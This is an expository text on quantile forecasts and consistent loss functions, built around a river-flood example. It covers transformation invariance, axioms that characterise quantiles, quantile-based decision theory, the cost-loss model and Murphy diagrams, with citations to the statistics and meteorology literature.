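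Under percentage error, smaller positive forecasts always do better, because the asset value is often so close to zero that its reciprocal has no finite mean. Mr. Bayes therefore forecasts 0.0000000001 and easily beats the other forecasters. Under relative error, he forecasts 2.366 times the mean.

Under absolute error, the statistician reported a mean and the evaluator scored it as if it were a median. Gneiting recommends disclosing the loss beforehand, or naming an elicitable summary and scoring it with a consistent loss. His practical example is the US Census Bureau, which planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census by five measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. Different summaries are optimal under these two measures, so no procedure could aim to minimise both.

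### Can forecasts reveal the loss behind them?

Often an outsider sees only a record of forecasts and outcomes, with no stated loss. If each forecast is an α-quantile, the outcome should fall at or below it a fraction α of the time, and nothing the forecaster knew should help to predict when it does. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann used this in 2005 to estimate α. Because they assumed linear loss, each estimate gave them the ratio of the loss from under-predicting to the loss from over-predicting by the same amount. They concluded that for some countries the International Monetary Fund weighted under-predicting a budget deficit up to three times as heavily as over-predicting it.

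Lieli and colleagues object that α can be inferred from the record but g cannot. They consider the functions g(t) = t^b for positive t, extended symmetrically to negative values. When α = 0.5 and the outcome is 1, forecasts of 2 and 0 incur the same loss if b = 1. If b = 3, the loss from forecasting 2 is seven times the loss from forecasting 0, and if b = 0.5, it is less than half. A forecaster with any of these losses reports the median.

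They also re-estimated α from the Fund's budget forecasts for France from 1980 to 2000. The estimate was 0.46 with b = 0.25, 0.45 with b = 1 and 0.33 with b = 3, each with a standard error of 0.11. None of these differs significantly from one half at the 5% level. Even if α were known to be one half, this would show that the Fund disliked both kinds of error equally only if the loss depended on nothing but the size and direction of the error. An analyst would have to defend this assumption on economic grounds, and Lieli and colleagues find that applied researchers typically do not.

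Limiting the forecaster to possible outcomes does not reveal g, although the same limit can distinguish between Bregman losses. Suppose that Y is either 0 or 1 and that the forecaster may answer only 0 or 1. Under squared error, the forecaster switches to 1 when the probability that Y = 1 passes 50%. Under one other Bregman loss the switch comes at 58%, and under another at 81%, even though all three losses lead to the mean when any answer is allowed. For generalised piecewise linear losses, the switch comes at 1 − α whatever g is. The mean is often not a possible outcome, like the 0.8 flooded days in the road example, so a forecaster limited to possible outcomes has to replace it, and the best replacement depends on the loss. At least one α-quantile is always a possible outcome, so the forecaster can still give an optimal answer without knowing g.

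Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2021), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, therefore estimate which summary a forecaster reports and do not try to estimate the loss. Even the summary can be ambiguous: in one of their simulations, where the predictive distributions are all normal, the same forecasts are both the 0.40 quantiles and the 0.35 expectiles.

They apply the method to the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth one quarter ahead, treating the forecasts as quantiles and using 176 quarters from 1969 to 2012. The forecasts issued near the end of the preceding quarter are compatible with a constant quantile level, which they estimate at 0.59 with a standard error of 0.04. A test of the hypothesis that these forecasts are medians gives a p-value of 0.02. The Federal Reserve's median is therefore probably a little below the published forecast.

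For the forecasts issued around the middle of the preceding quarter, a constant level fits less well, although the evidence against it is modest (p = 0.07). A level that rises with the forecast itself fits better:

level = Φ(−0.10 + 0.11 × predicted growth in percent).

A forecast of zero growth is then roughly the 0.46 quantile, and a forecast of 6% is roughly the 0.71 quantile. This rise in the quantile level is statistically significant (p = 0.01), but for negative forecasts the data rule out the median only in extreme cases.

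A single generalised piecewise linear loss cannot produce this pattern, because its α is fixed. The Federal Reserve's staff may weigh errors differently in good times and bad. Schmidt and colleagues note that the staff may instead overreact to news, or underestimate how strongly policy pulls growth back towards its long-run trend. In either of those two cases the predictive distribution is wrong, and we cannot use the estimated level to infer how the staff weigh errors.

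## What stays the same when the variable is transformed?

The town's forecaster predicts the river's peak flow, but most people who use the forecast need other quantities. The fire service wants to know how deep the water will be in the high street, and the treasurer of a village downstream wants to know how much the damage will cost. Depth and damage both rise with the peak flow Y, so each can be written as h(Y) for some increasing function h.

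Suppose the village's damage, in millions, is (flow/100)³. The 0.9 quantile of the flow is 189.8 units, so the 0.9 quantile of the damage is 1.898³ = 6.84 million. The treasurer can work this out from the flow forecast without a separate forecast of damage.

The quantile's level is invariant: it stays at 0.9 when flow is converted to damage. Its value is equivariant, meaning that it changes by the same function that converts flow to damage, here from 189.8 units to 6.84 million. Both properties hold because "the flow is at most 189.8" and "the damage is at most 6.84 million" describe the same event and therefore have the same probability.

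### Why a quantile passes through an increasing function

If h is strictly increasing, then Y ≤ q exactly when h(Y) ≤ h(q), and Y < q exactly when h(Y) < h(q). The corresponding probabilities are therefore equal, so if q is an α-quantile of Y, then h(q) is an α-quantile of h(Y).

Many real conversions are less tidy. A turbine's output levels off in strong wind, and damage may jump when a dyke gives way. So let h be any function that never decreases, and let q be any α-quantile of Y. Then

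P(h(Y) < h(q)) ≤ P(Y < q) ≤ α ≤ P(Y ≤ q) ≤ P(h(Y) ≤ h(q)).

The two outer inequalities hold because h(Y) < h(q) implies Y < q, and Y ≤ q implies h(Y) ≤ h(q). So h(q) is an α-quantile of h(Y), even if h has jumps or flat stretches.

Complications begin when someone wants a single number. Suppose they always take the lower quantile, the smallest value at which F reaches α. Hosseini proves that h carries the lower quantile of Y to the lower quantile of h(Y) if h is left-continuous, which means that h(x) approaches h(q) as x rises towards q. Let q be the lower α-quantile of Y. A short version of the proof has two steps:

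- The distribution function of h(Y) has reached α at h(q), by the right-hand half of the chain above.
- It has not reached α at any z below h(q). By left-continuity, some r below q already has h(r) above z. If h(Y) is at most z, then Y must be below r, so P(h(Y) ≤ z) is at most F(r). But F(r) is less than α, because q is the smallest value at which F reaches α.

The upper quantile obeys the same rule if h is right-continuous.

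Textbooks by Koenker and by Hao and Naiman state the property without any such condition, and Hosseini gives a counterexample. Let Y be uniform between 0 and 1, so that its median is 0.5. Let h leave values below 0.5 unchanged and add 5 to all others. Then h(0.5) = 5.5, but h(Y) falls below 0.5 half the time, so its lower median is 0.5. Under the general definition, 0.5, 5.5 and every number between them are medians of h(Y). The probability that h(Y) falls strictly between 0.5 and 5.5 is zero, as it is for any variable and two of its quantiles at the same level.

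That guarantee may be of little use to a treasurer if damage jumps at a threshold. Suppose the village's dyke fails at exactly 189.8 units, so that damage is zero below that flow and 7 million at or above it. Every figure from zero to 7 million is then a 0.9 quantile of damage. If the dyke fails at 189 units instead, the quantile is 7 million, and if it fails at 190, the quantile is zero. The quantile is ambiguous only if h jumps exactly at q, which would be a coincidence. But when the jump is merely close to q, a tiny error in the flow forecast or the survey of the dyke can change the damage quantile completely.

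### Decreasing functions and averaged medians

A decreasing function turns the α quantile of a variable into the 1 − α quantile of the transformed variable. For example, the clearance under a bridge shrinks as the river's flow increases. If the flow has a 90% chance of being at or below some value, the clearance has a 90% chance of being at or above the corresponding value, so the 0.9 quantile of flow becomes the 0.1 quantile of clearance.

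It also swaps the lower and upper quantiles. In the flooded-road example, every number from 1 to 2 is a 0.8 quantile of the number of flooded days. The number of dry days in the week is 7 minus the number of flooded ones, and its 0.2 quantiles run from 5 to 6. The lower one, 5, is 7 minus the upper quantile of flooded days. Hosseini proves the general rule for a decreasing, right-continuous h:

lower α-quantile of h(Y) = h(upper (1 − α)-quantile of Y).

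The decision stays the same. If the town forecasts too little flow, it forecasts too much clearance, so the costs of 9 and 1 swap. The quantile level for clearance is then 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1, which corresponds to the same flow.

When the number of observations is even, most people report the average of the two middle values as the median. This breaks equivariance even for smooth, strictly increasing functions. Hosseini imagines a supervisor who asks two students for the median of ten earthquakes. The data list each earthquake's shaking amplitude and its magnitude, the base-10 logarithm of the amplitude. One student averages the two middle amplitudes, 163,976 and 194,729, and gets 179,352. The other averages the two middle magnitudes, 5.21478 and 5.28943, and gets 5.2521, which converts to an amplitude of 178,692.

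Both answers lie between the two middle earthquakes, so both are medians under the general definition. They differ because averaging depends on the distances between values, which the logarithm changes. The difference here is under half a per cent, but it grows as the two values move further apart. If the eighteenth and nineteenth runs of a flood ensemble are 200 and 400 units, averaging them gives 300, while averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 283. Always taking the lower value gives 200 on both scales.

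### What happens to the mean

The village's mean damage is 3.08 million, but the damage at the mean flow of 113.3 units is only 1.45 million. A treasurer who put the mean flow into the damage formula would budget for less than half of the average damage. The cube gets steeper as flow increases, so a flood above the mean raises damage by more than an equally distant flood below the mean lowers it. More generally, Jensen's inequality states that the mean of h(Y) is at least h of the mean when h is convex, and at most h of the mean when h is concave. The two are equal for every distribution only when h is a straight line, h(y) = a + by.

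The probability that a variable stays below its mean also depends on the scale. It is 60% for the flow and 77% for the damage.

The same problem often arises when people forecast skewed quantities, such as prices or river flows, by fitting a model to the logarithm of the variable, forecasting the mean of the logarithm, and exponentiating the result. For the town, the mean of the logarithm is ln 100, so this procedure gives 100 units. That is the median flow, because the errors on the log scale are symmetric, which makes the mean of the logarithm also its median, and exponentiating the median of the logarithm gives the median of the flow. To get the mean flow, the forecaster has to multiply by exp(0.5²/2) = 1.133, a correction specific to the lognormal distribution. If the errors on the log scale are not symmetric, the procedure gives the geometric mean, which need not be the median either.

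Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, work out what a forecaster should report when the loss is the squared error between g(x) and g(y). The best report is the mean on the scale g, converted back:

g⁻¹(mean of g(Y)).

If ln Y is normal with mean μ and variance σ², and g is the power function y^a, then g⁻¹(E[g(Y)]) equals exp(μ + aσ²/2), which rises with a. A larger a therefore gives a model a higher target, which helps to explain an earlier finding in hydrology that a river model predicted high flows better when its developers trained it with larger values of a.

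For a quantile, the target stays put. The next table shows the town's best capacity under three kinds of loss, with the error measured first in the logarithm of flow, then in flow and then in its cube:

| Scale of the error | Squared error | Squared error, weights 9 to 1 | Linear loss, rates 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of flow | 100 | 153.8 | 189.8 |
| Flow | 113.3 | 173.6 | 189.8 |
| Cube of flow | 145.5 | 215.7 | 189.8 |

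A town that used weighted squared error would have to choose a scale before ordering any pumps. That choice could change the order by about 60 units, even with the same forecast and weights.

### One decision on every scale

The last column of the table follows from the loss theorem in the previous section and equivariance. If the losses from forecasting too high and too low are both linear in g, a decision maker can convert the forecast to the scale g, choose the α-quantile there, and convert it back. The result is the α-quantile of Y, whatever the scale was. In Gneiting's terms, a loss is equivariant for a set of functions if transforming the outcome transforms the best decision in the same way. Any loss that depends only on the error x − y is equivariant under shifts by a constant, while generalised piecewise linear losses are equivariant under every increasing transformation.

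*Quantiles as minimizers* (2014) describes it as surprising that medians depend only on the order of the real numbers, not on the distances between them, even though a median minimises an average distance. Scale invariance helps explain this. Stretching part of the axis changes the distances, but the best decision still has half the probability on each side.

The town's engineers and accountants can disagree about whether to measure the loss in flow, depth or money and still rent the same number of pumps, as long as both costs are linear on whichever scale is used and their ratio is 9 to 1.

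### What does depend on the scale

The scale still affects which of two wrong decisions is better. Linear and logarithmic loss gave opposite rankings of 130 and 290 units, and using the cube of the flow can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the town can rent only 113.3 or 290 units. With rates of 9 and 1 per unit of flow, 290 has the lower expected loss, 187 against 224. With the same rates per unit of (flow/100)³, 113.3 has the lower expected loss, 20.1 against 25.4. The cube stretches the upper end of the scale, so the excess capacity counts for more.

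A reversal like this requires the two decisions to lie on opposite sides of the quantile. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, discuss order-sensitivity, which means that a forecast lying between the true quantile and a second forecast has the lower expected loss. Strictly consistent losses for a single number have this property under weak conditions. So 250 units beat 290 on every strictly increasing scale, and 130 beat 113.3. Order-sensitivity is less help in comparing two forecasters over many days, because each will be too high on some days and too low on others, and the order of their average scores can then change with the scale.

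Suppose an epidemic forecaster's 0.9 quantile is 20% below the actual number of weekly cases in two countries, one with 100,000 cases and the other with 1,000. Under linear loss, the error in the larger country counts a hundred times as much, so ranking forecasters by average loss mostly reflects how they did in large countries and at the peaks of waves. If the loss is linear in the logarithm of cases, the two errors count equally. Because a count can be zero, the scorer might use ln(1 + cases) instead, which is also an increasing function, so forecasters can still submit the same 0.9 quantiles. If the scorer had asked for means and used squared error, each change of scale would have changed the optimal forecast as well as the ranking.

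An example with house prices combines the two effects. Tyralis and Papacharalampous predict the prices of Melbourne houses from their floor area, using half of 8,798 records to fit the model and half to test it. They fit it three times, each time minimising the squared error in price^a, with a equal to 1/2, 1 or 2. Each version has the lowest error on the scale used to fit it. The version with a = 2 has the highest error on the other two scales, but on its own scale it scores 7.08, against 7.75 and 7.81 for the others. The rankings differ partly because the three versions estimate different summaries of the price distribution, a problem that quantile forecasters avoid.

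Fissler and Ziegel recommend that an evaluator of quantile forecasts choose the scale using the actual costs, if the decision maker knows them. Otherwise, they suggest asking which changes to the data should leave the ranking of forecasts unchanged. For a temperature, the ranking should not depend on where the zero of the scale lies, which leaves essentially only ordinary linear loss. A river flow has a natural zero, so the evaluator might require only that the ranking not depend on the units. Linear loss in the logarithm of the flow or in any power of it meets this requirement, so invariance narrows the choice of scale for a flow but does not settle it.

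### Do only quantiles have this property?

If we add a constant to a variable or multiply it by a positive number, its mean, expectiles and expected shortfall change in the same way. Quantiles are the only summaries that change in the same way as the variable under every continuous increasing function. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022) prove this in *One axiom to rule them all* for any single-number summary that depends only on the predictive distribution. The lowest and highest possible values count as quantiles here, at levels 0 and 1.

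Let R be a rule that commutes with every continuous increasing function h, including functions with flat stretches, so that R(h(Y)) = h(R(Y)). Let U be uniform between 0 and 1, and let p = R(U). The function that raises all values below 0 to 0 and lowers all values above 1 to 1 leaves U unchanged, so it must also leave p unchanged. Hence p lies between 0 and 1.

Now take a bounded Y, and let Q be the function that gives its quantile at each level. Feeding U into Q produces a variable with the same distribution as Y. (Computer simulations often generate random numbers this way.) If Q has no jumps, it is itself a continuous increasing function, so

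R(Y) = R(Q(U)) = Q(R(U)) = Q(p).

The rule therefore returns the p-quantile of every such Y, with the same p for all of them. Q jumps wherever F is flat between possible outcomes, and most of the full proof shows that the rule must also return a p-quantile for distributions with these jumps.

Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, had reached a similar result from three axioms. The first, which he calls ordinal covariance, requires the rule to commute only with strictly increasing continuous functions. The second is a continuity condition. The third requires the rule to respect first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that if, for every threshold, one distribution is at least as likely as another to exceed it, the rule must not assign that distribution a lower number.

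Ordinal covariance is not enough by itself to make a rule a quantile. Consider an artificial rule that gives the 0.9 quantile if some single value has positive probability, and the median otherwise. A strictly increasing continuous function never creates or removes such a value, so the rule commutes with all of these functions, yet it is not a quantile at any fixed level. Fadina and colleagues exclude it by requiring rules to commute with functions that have flat stretches too. A cap is one such function. For the town's flow, the rule gives the median, 100. If an insurer caps the flow it recognises at 300, the value 300 gets positive probability and the rule gives the 0.9 quantile, 189.8, although a cap at 300 should not affect a reported flow of 100.

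Fadina and colleagues show that no rule can commute with all increasing functions if those that jump are included. Suppose that a rule reports r for a continuous Y. One contract pays 1 if Y is at least r and 0 otherwise, and another pays 1 if Y exceeds r and 0 otherwise. The payments differ only when Y equals r, which has probability zero, so they have the same distribution and the rule must report the same number for both. But to commute with both contracts, it would have to report 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Allowing only left-continuous jumps singles out the lower quantile, and allowing only right-continuous jumps singles out the upper quantile.

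If a rule must also commute with decreasing functions, only the median qualifies, at least for distributions without gaps. Much weaker requirements still lead to quantiles. *Quantiles and Medians* shows that its versions of the theorem hold even if the rule has to commute only with increasing concave functions, such as a utility function with diminishing returns. Fadina and colleagues also show that, given a standard continuity condition, it is enough for the rule to commute with adding a constant and with multiplying gains by one factor and losses by another. The mean does not commute with the second of these operations, for example when a government taxes profits but gives no relief for losses.

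*An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021) weakens the axiom to locality. A rule is local if its answer stays the same when the distribution changes only at some distance from that answer. Locality allows a larger family of rules, the Λ-quantiles, whose level can vary with the size of the loss.

Value-at-risk is a quantile, so these theorems characterise it too, but they support its use only to the extent that the axiom is desirable. Bank losses are measured in money, and a regulator may care a great deal whether a bad year costs twice the bank's capital or twenty times. That regulator has no reason to want a measure that is preserved under every increasing transformation of the scale. The axiom is more attractive when there is no good reason to prefer one scale over another.

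### Choosing between options by a quantile

Some decision theorists have built a theory of choice on this property. According to *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023), Charles Manski proposed it in 1988. A decision maker fixes a level τ and picks the option with the highest τ-quantile of utility. For any increasing utility function u, the τ-quantile of u(outcome) is u applied to the τ-quantile of the outcome. The ranking of the options is therefore the same for every increasing u, and the decision maker only needs to rank the outcomes from worst to best.

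The town minimises an expected loss, and its best decision is a quantile of the flow. A quantile maximiser instead uses the quantile to judge each option and never takes an expectation.

Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, points out that the theory suits outcomes with an order but no meaningful distances, such as careers, online ratings or grades from A to F. Suppose a student can take an easy course, with a certain B, or a hard one, with a 60% chance of an A and a 40% chance of a D. To compare expected utilities, the student has to turn the grades into numbers. With 4 points for an A, 3 for a B and 1 for a D, the easy course has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2.8. If an A is worth 5 points instead, the hard course has the higher expected utility, 3.4 against 3. A student who maximises the median takes the hard course under any increasing scale of points,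 because its median grade is an A. A student with τ = 0.3 takes the easy course, because the 0.3 quantile of the hard one is a D.

The level τ represents the decision maker's attitude toward risk, as the curvature of the utility function does in expected utility theory. At τ = 0, the decision maker compares options only by their worst possible outcomes, which is the maxmin rule, and at τ = 1 only by their best. Critics of maxmin object that it bases the choice on outcomes that may be extremely unlikely, so a person who followed it would never drive or invest. Levels between 0 and 1 avoid this problem and still require only a ranking of outcomes. Rostek gives axioms under which a person's choices reveal both τ and the person's subjective probabilities, which are unique when τ is strictly between 0 and 1.

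The theory can also help someone who decides for other people, such as an official who knows that everybody prefers more income to less but does not know anyone's utility function. A ranking by quantiles is the same for every increasing utility function. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) applies the idea to the distribution of welfare across a population, where the chosen quantile level expresses an attitude to inequality instead of risk. It illustrates the approach with British data on how people value different states of health.

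Ignoring distances also has a drawback. If failing the hard course meant expulsion instead of a D, the student who maximises the median would still take it, because the probability below the median would still be 40%, however bad the outcomes there are. Rostek warns that quantile maximisation does not capture a preference for diversification and should not be used where the spread of outcomes is a concern. A decision maker cannot easily fix this while still relying only on the order of outcomes. As she notes, Chambers showed that quantiles are essentially the only criteria that use just this order and also respect first-order stochastic dominance.

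Quantiles also cause difficulty when decisions unfold over time. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) notes that they do not obey the law of iterated expectations, under which the overall average is the probability-weighted average of the averages in each scenario. Suppose there are three equally likely scenarios. In two of them, a project earns 10 with probability 2/3 and nothing otherwise. In the third, it earns nothing. The medians in the three scenarios are 10, 10 and 0, and the median of those is 10. But the project earns nothing with probability 5/9, so its overall median is 0. Someone who values the project at its median would therefore pay 5 for it if they took the median in two steps, but not if they took it all at once.

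A theory of choices over time must therefore specify how the decision maker combines the steps. *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025) credits de Castro and Galvao (2019) with a dynamically consistent model, in which later choices do not overturn earlier plans. In 2022 they supplied axioms for both the one-period and the dynamic theory.

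## How does a quantile turn a forecast into a trigger?

The town had to decide how many pumps to rent, but other people who use the same flood forecast only have to decide whether to act. Suppose a riverside warehouse floods if the peak flow exceeds 180 units. The owner can move the stock upstairs for 10,000, or leave it and lose 100,000 if the warehouse floods. The owner needs a trigger, a rule chosen in advance for when to move the stock.

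### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists study such choices with the cost-loss model. Protection costs C whether or not the event happens. Without protection, the user loses L if the event happens and nothing otherwise:

| | Event does not happen | Event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
| Do nothing | 0 | L |

If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs Lp on average, so protecting is cheaper when

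p > C/L.

The user's cost-loss ratio, C/L, is 0.1 for the warehouse. The ratio lies between 0 and 1 because nobody would pay more for protection than the loss it prevents. If moving the stock would save only part of it, L is the value of that part.

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, dates the model to Ångström in 1922. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, cite Thompson (1952), Murphy (1977) and Richardson (2000) for the model's classical form. Researchers at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts turned to it in the late 1990s, according to the centre's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*. Ensembles were new to many users then, and it was not obvious how to make a practical decision from a range of possible outcomes.

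### From a probability to a quantile

The same rule can be written in the units of the forecast. Let α = 1 − C/L, and let q be the lower α-quantile, the smallest value at which F reaches α. Then for any threshold t,

P(Y > t) > C/L exactly when q > t.

The left side means that F(t) is less than α. In that case F has not reached α at t or at any lower value, so q, the smallest value at which it does, is above t. Conversely, if q is above t, then F has not reached α at t. The proof works for any F, including one with jumps or flat stretches.

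For the warehouse, α is 0.9 and the quantile of the flow is 189.8 units. This is above the flood threshold of 180, so the owner should move the stock. The owner of a second warehouse, which has the same costs but floods only above 200 units, should leave the stock where it is. The probabilities lead to the same decisions. The flow exceeds 180 with probability 0.120 and 200 with probability 0.083, so doing nothing would cost the first owner 12,000 on average and the second 8,300, compared with 10,000 for moving the stock. But with the quantile, neither owner has to work out a probability for their own threshold.

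If the probability equals C/L exactly, protecting and doing nothing cost the same on average. Suppose a delivery firm loses money if the low-lying road floods on more than one day next week, which has probability 0.2, and suppose its cost-loss ratio is also 0.2. The 0.8 quantiles of the number of flooded days run from 1 to 2. The lower one is not above 1, so a firm that uses it does nothing. The upper one is above 1, so a firm that uses that one protects. Both firms have made an optimal choice. More generally, any α-quantile x will do:

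- If x > t, then F(t) ≤ P(Y < x) ≤ α, so protecting is at least as good as doing nothing.
- If x ≤ t, then F(t) ≥ F(x) ≥ α, so doing nothing is at least as good as protecting.

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues use a slightly different rule, in which the event happens when the outcome reaches the threshold, and they protect when its probability is at least C/L. This is exactly equivalent to protecting when the upper quantile is at least t. For a continuous quantity such as river flow, the two versions differ only in ties. For whole numbers, the choice between "more than" and "at least" matters more. The road floods on more than one day with probability 0.2, but on at least one day with probability 0.5.

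### Who can share a quantile?

The next table applies the rule to four thresholds and four cost-loss ratios, using the town's forecast.

| Threshold | Probability of exceeding it | C/L = 0.25 (quantile 140.1) | C/L = 0.10 (quantile 189.8) | C/L = 0.05 (quantile 227.6) | C/L = 0.02 (quantile 279.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.209 | wait | act | act | act |
| 180 | 0.120 | wait | act | act | act |
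| 200 | 0.083 | wait | wait | act | act |
| 250 | 0.033 | wait | wait | wait | act |

A single quantile serves every user with the same ratio (one column), whatever their thresholds. The forecaster can publish 189.8 without knowing anyone's threshold, and each user with a ratio of 0.1 can compare it with their own. Users who share a threshold but have different ratios (one row) can all use a single probability. Users who differ in both need several quantiles, several probabilities or the full distribution.

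Richardson lists some cost-loss ratios from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. If high values are the danger, these ratios correspond to quantile levels between 0.875 and 0.99. A small ensemble estimates the upper end of that range poorly. With 20 equally weighted runs, for example, every level above 0.95 gives the highest run. In Richardson's idealised calculations, going from 10 runs to 50 helps all users, but for rare events, enlarging the ensemble further mainly helps users with low ratios.

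Richardson also measures what a forecast is worth to each user. Without a forecast, the user's best policy is either always to protect or never to protect, whichever is cheaper. The value of a forecast is the saving it brings over that policy, as a share of what a perfect forecast would save. He applied this measure to ECMWF's five-day-ahead forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day, made in the winter of 2001–02. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the possible saving, but gave nothing to those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. All users did better when they acted on the ensemble's probabilities, each using a probability threshold suited to their own ratio.

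A forecast can help most when the user's cost-loss ratio equals the long-run frequency of the event. Always protecting and never protecting then cost the same on average, so the long-run frequency alone gives the user no reason to prefer either.

Evaluations of AI weather models now report the same measure, as in *GenCast* (2023) for medium-range forecasts and *MW-Nowcast* (2026) for extreme rain up to six hours ahead. For each cost-loss ratio, both papers try every available probability threshold and report the best result. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues call this the potential value, because users can count on it only after correcting the forecast's biases. Someone who acts whenever the stated probability exceeds C/L may get less value.

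### When the forecast is biased

The trigger is optimal only if the forecast is reliable, meaning that events with a forecast probability of 10% happen 10% of the time. Suppose the town's forecaster has the right median but is overconfident, and gives the logarithm of the flow a standard deviation of 0.5 when it should be 0.6. The true 0.9 quantile is then 215.7 units, and the flow exceeds 200 with probability 0.124, so the owner of the second warehouse should have moved the stock. Using the forecast probability of exceeding 200 instead of the quantile would not have helped, because both come from the same faulty distribution.

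Taggart and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in two years of daily rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. They penalised misses three times as heavily as false alarms, which makes 0.75 the right quantile level for a reliable forecast. For example, a warning for more than 100 mm should go out when the 0.75 quantile is above 100 mm, or equivalently when the probability of exceeding 100 mm is above 25%. The official forecast, which meteorologists edit by hand, scored best at its 0.66 quantile, and an automated forecast scored best at its 0.84 quantile. So at the thresholds tested, 50 and 100 mm, the official forecast tended to be too high and the automated one too low. Changing the levels improved the scores by 7% and 3% respectively. Because the researchers chose the levels and measured the improvement on the same data, the gains on new forecasts would probably be smaller.

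### A bet on one threshold

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* explains the trigger through a bet. Quinn can bet that an outcome will exceed a threshold θ, losing his stake if it does not and collecting winnings larger than the stake if it does. With a stake of 1 and winnings of 10, a successful bet nets him 9. Under the town's forecast, a bet on 180 units gains 0.12 × 9 − 0.88 × 1 = 0.2 on average, while a bet on 200 loses 0.17. With these amounts, Quinn should bet exactly when his 0.9 quantile is above θ. The warehouse owner faces the same decision, since moving the stock costs 10,000 and saves 100,000 if there is a flood.

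Now suppose that someone bases the decision on some number x, which need not be a quantile, and acts when x is above θ. A person who knew the outcome y in advance would act only when y is above θ. Compared with that person, the user wastes C on a false alarm and loses an extra L − C on a miss. Dividing both amounts by L gives the elementary loss:

E_θ(x, y) = 1 − α if y ≤ θ < x (a false alarm),

E_θ(x, y) = α if x ≤ θ < y (a miss),

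E_θ(x, y) = 0 otherwise.

This is the generalised piecewise linear loss in which g is a single step at θ. The loss is zero when x and y fall on the same side of θ, and otherwise it does not depend on how far apart they are.

A fixed loss leads to a quantile here, unlike the lump-sum penalty for running out of stock, because the warehouse floods at 180 units whatever its owner decides. In the stock example, the decision itself set the level at which the penalty applied.

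If the loss grows as the outcome moves further beyond θ, the trigger should use the mean or another expectile instead of a quantile. Eve, another character in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, can pay θ for a company's uncertain future profit y. Without taxes, she should invest when the mean of y is above θ. If the government takes half of any gain and gives no relief for losses, she should invest only when the expectile at level 1/3 is above θ.

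### Adding up the thresholds

Renting pumps is a series of yes-or-no decisions, one for each unit of capacity. A town that rents 120 units and then faces a peak of 150 has wrongly turned down 30 units. Each miss costs it 9, which gives the total of 270 found earlier.

The same sum works in general. If x is below y, the elementary loss is α at every threshold from x up to y and zero at all others. Adding over thresholds, which means integrating over θ, gives α(y − x). If x is above y, the same calculation gives (1 − α)(x − y). Therefore

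∫ E_θ(x, y) dθ = the linear loss with rates α and 1 − α.

The sum also shows why the α-quantile minimises expected linear loss. It is a best choice at every threshold, so no other number can give a lower total loss.

The thresholds can have different weights. If a threshold θ has weight g′(θ), integrating the loss from x to y gives α(g(y) − g(x)), the generalised piecewise linear loss. Where g jumps, a single threshold has positive weight. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* proves that, under mild conditions, every consistent loss for a quantile is a weighted sum of elementary losses, and that g uniquely determines the weights.

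We can read the weights as describing how much each threshold matters to the users. Linear loss gives every threshold the same weight. Logarithmic loss gives a threshold θ the weight 1/θ, so a threshold of 100 counts twice as much as one of 200. For the wind farm, thresholds above 20 metres per second have no weight.

### Murphy diagrams

A Murphy diagram plots a forecaster's average elementary loss against θ. The quantile level α is fixed, so all users in the diagram share a cost-loss ratio, and each value of θ represents users with that threshold. The area under the curve is the forecaster's average linear loss. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* introduced the diagram and named it after Murphy, who had drawn similar plots for probability forecasts in 1977.

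The diagram shows why linear and logarithmic loss ranked renting 130 and 290 units differently. For thresholds below 130 or from 290 upwards, both numbers lead to the same action. Between them, 290 means acting and 130 means waiting. At a threshold of 150, the expected elementary loss is 0.079 for 290 and 0.188 for 130. At 250, it is 0.097 for 290 and 0.030 for 130. The two curves cross at the quantile, 189.8. With equal weights, as in linear loss, the area under the curve is slightly smaller for 130, but logarithmic loss gives more weight to the lower thresholds, where 290 has the smaller expected loss.

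If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster is at least as good for any choice of weights, and therefore under every consistent loss for that quantile and for every user with the corresponding cost-loss ratio. This is called dominance, and it applies only to that quantile level. A forecaster who dominates at 0.9 may still be worse at 0.5, so users with a ratio of 0.5 need a separate diagram.

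Each curve in a Murphy diagram is a series of flat steps that can change height only at a forecast or an outcome, so checking a past record for dominance only requires comparing the curves at that finite set of values. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* draws the diagram for 5,136 hourly forecasts of the 0.9 quantile of wind speed at a wind farm in the Pacific Northwest. One set of forecasts comes from a regime-switching model and the other from a simpler autoregressive model, which predicts the wind from its recent values. The wind stayed below the forecast 89.7% of the time for the regime-switching model and 90.9% for the simpler one, both close to the intended 90%. The regime-switching forecasts averaged 9.2 metres per second, compared with 9.7 for the simpler model, which suggests that they were sharper. They also perform better in the Murphy diagram.

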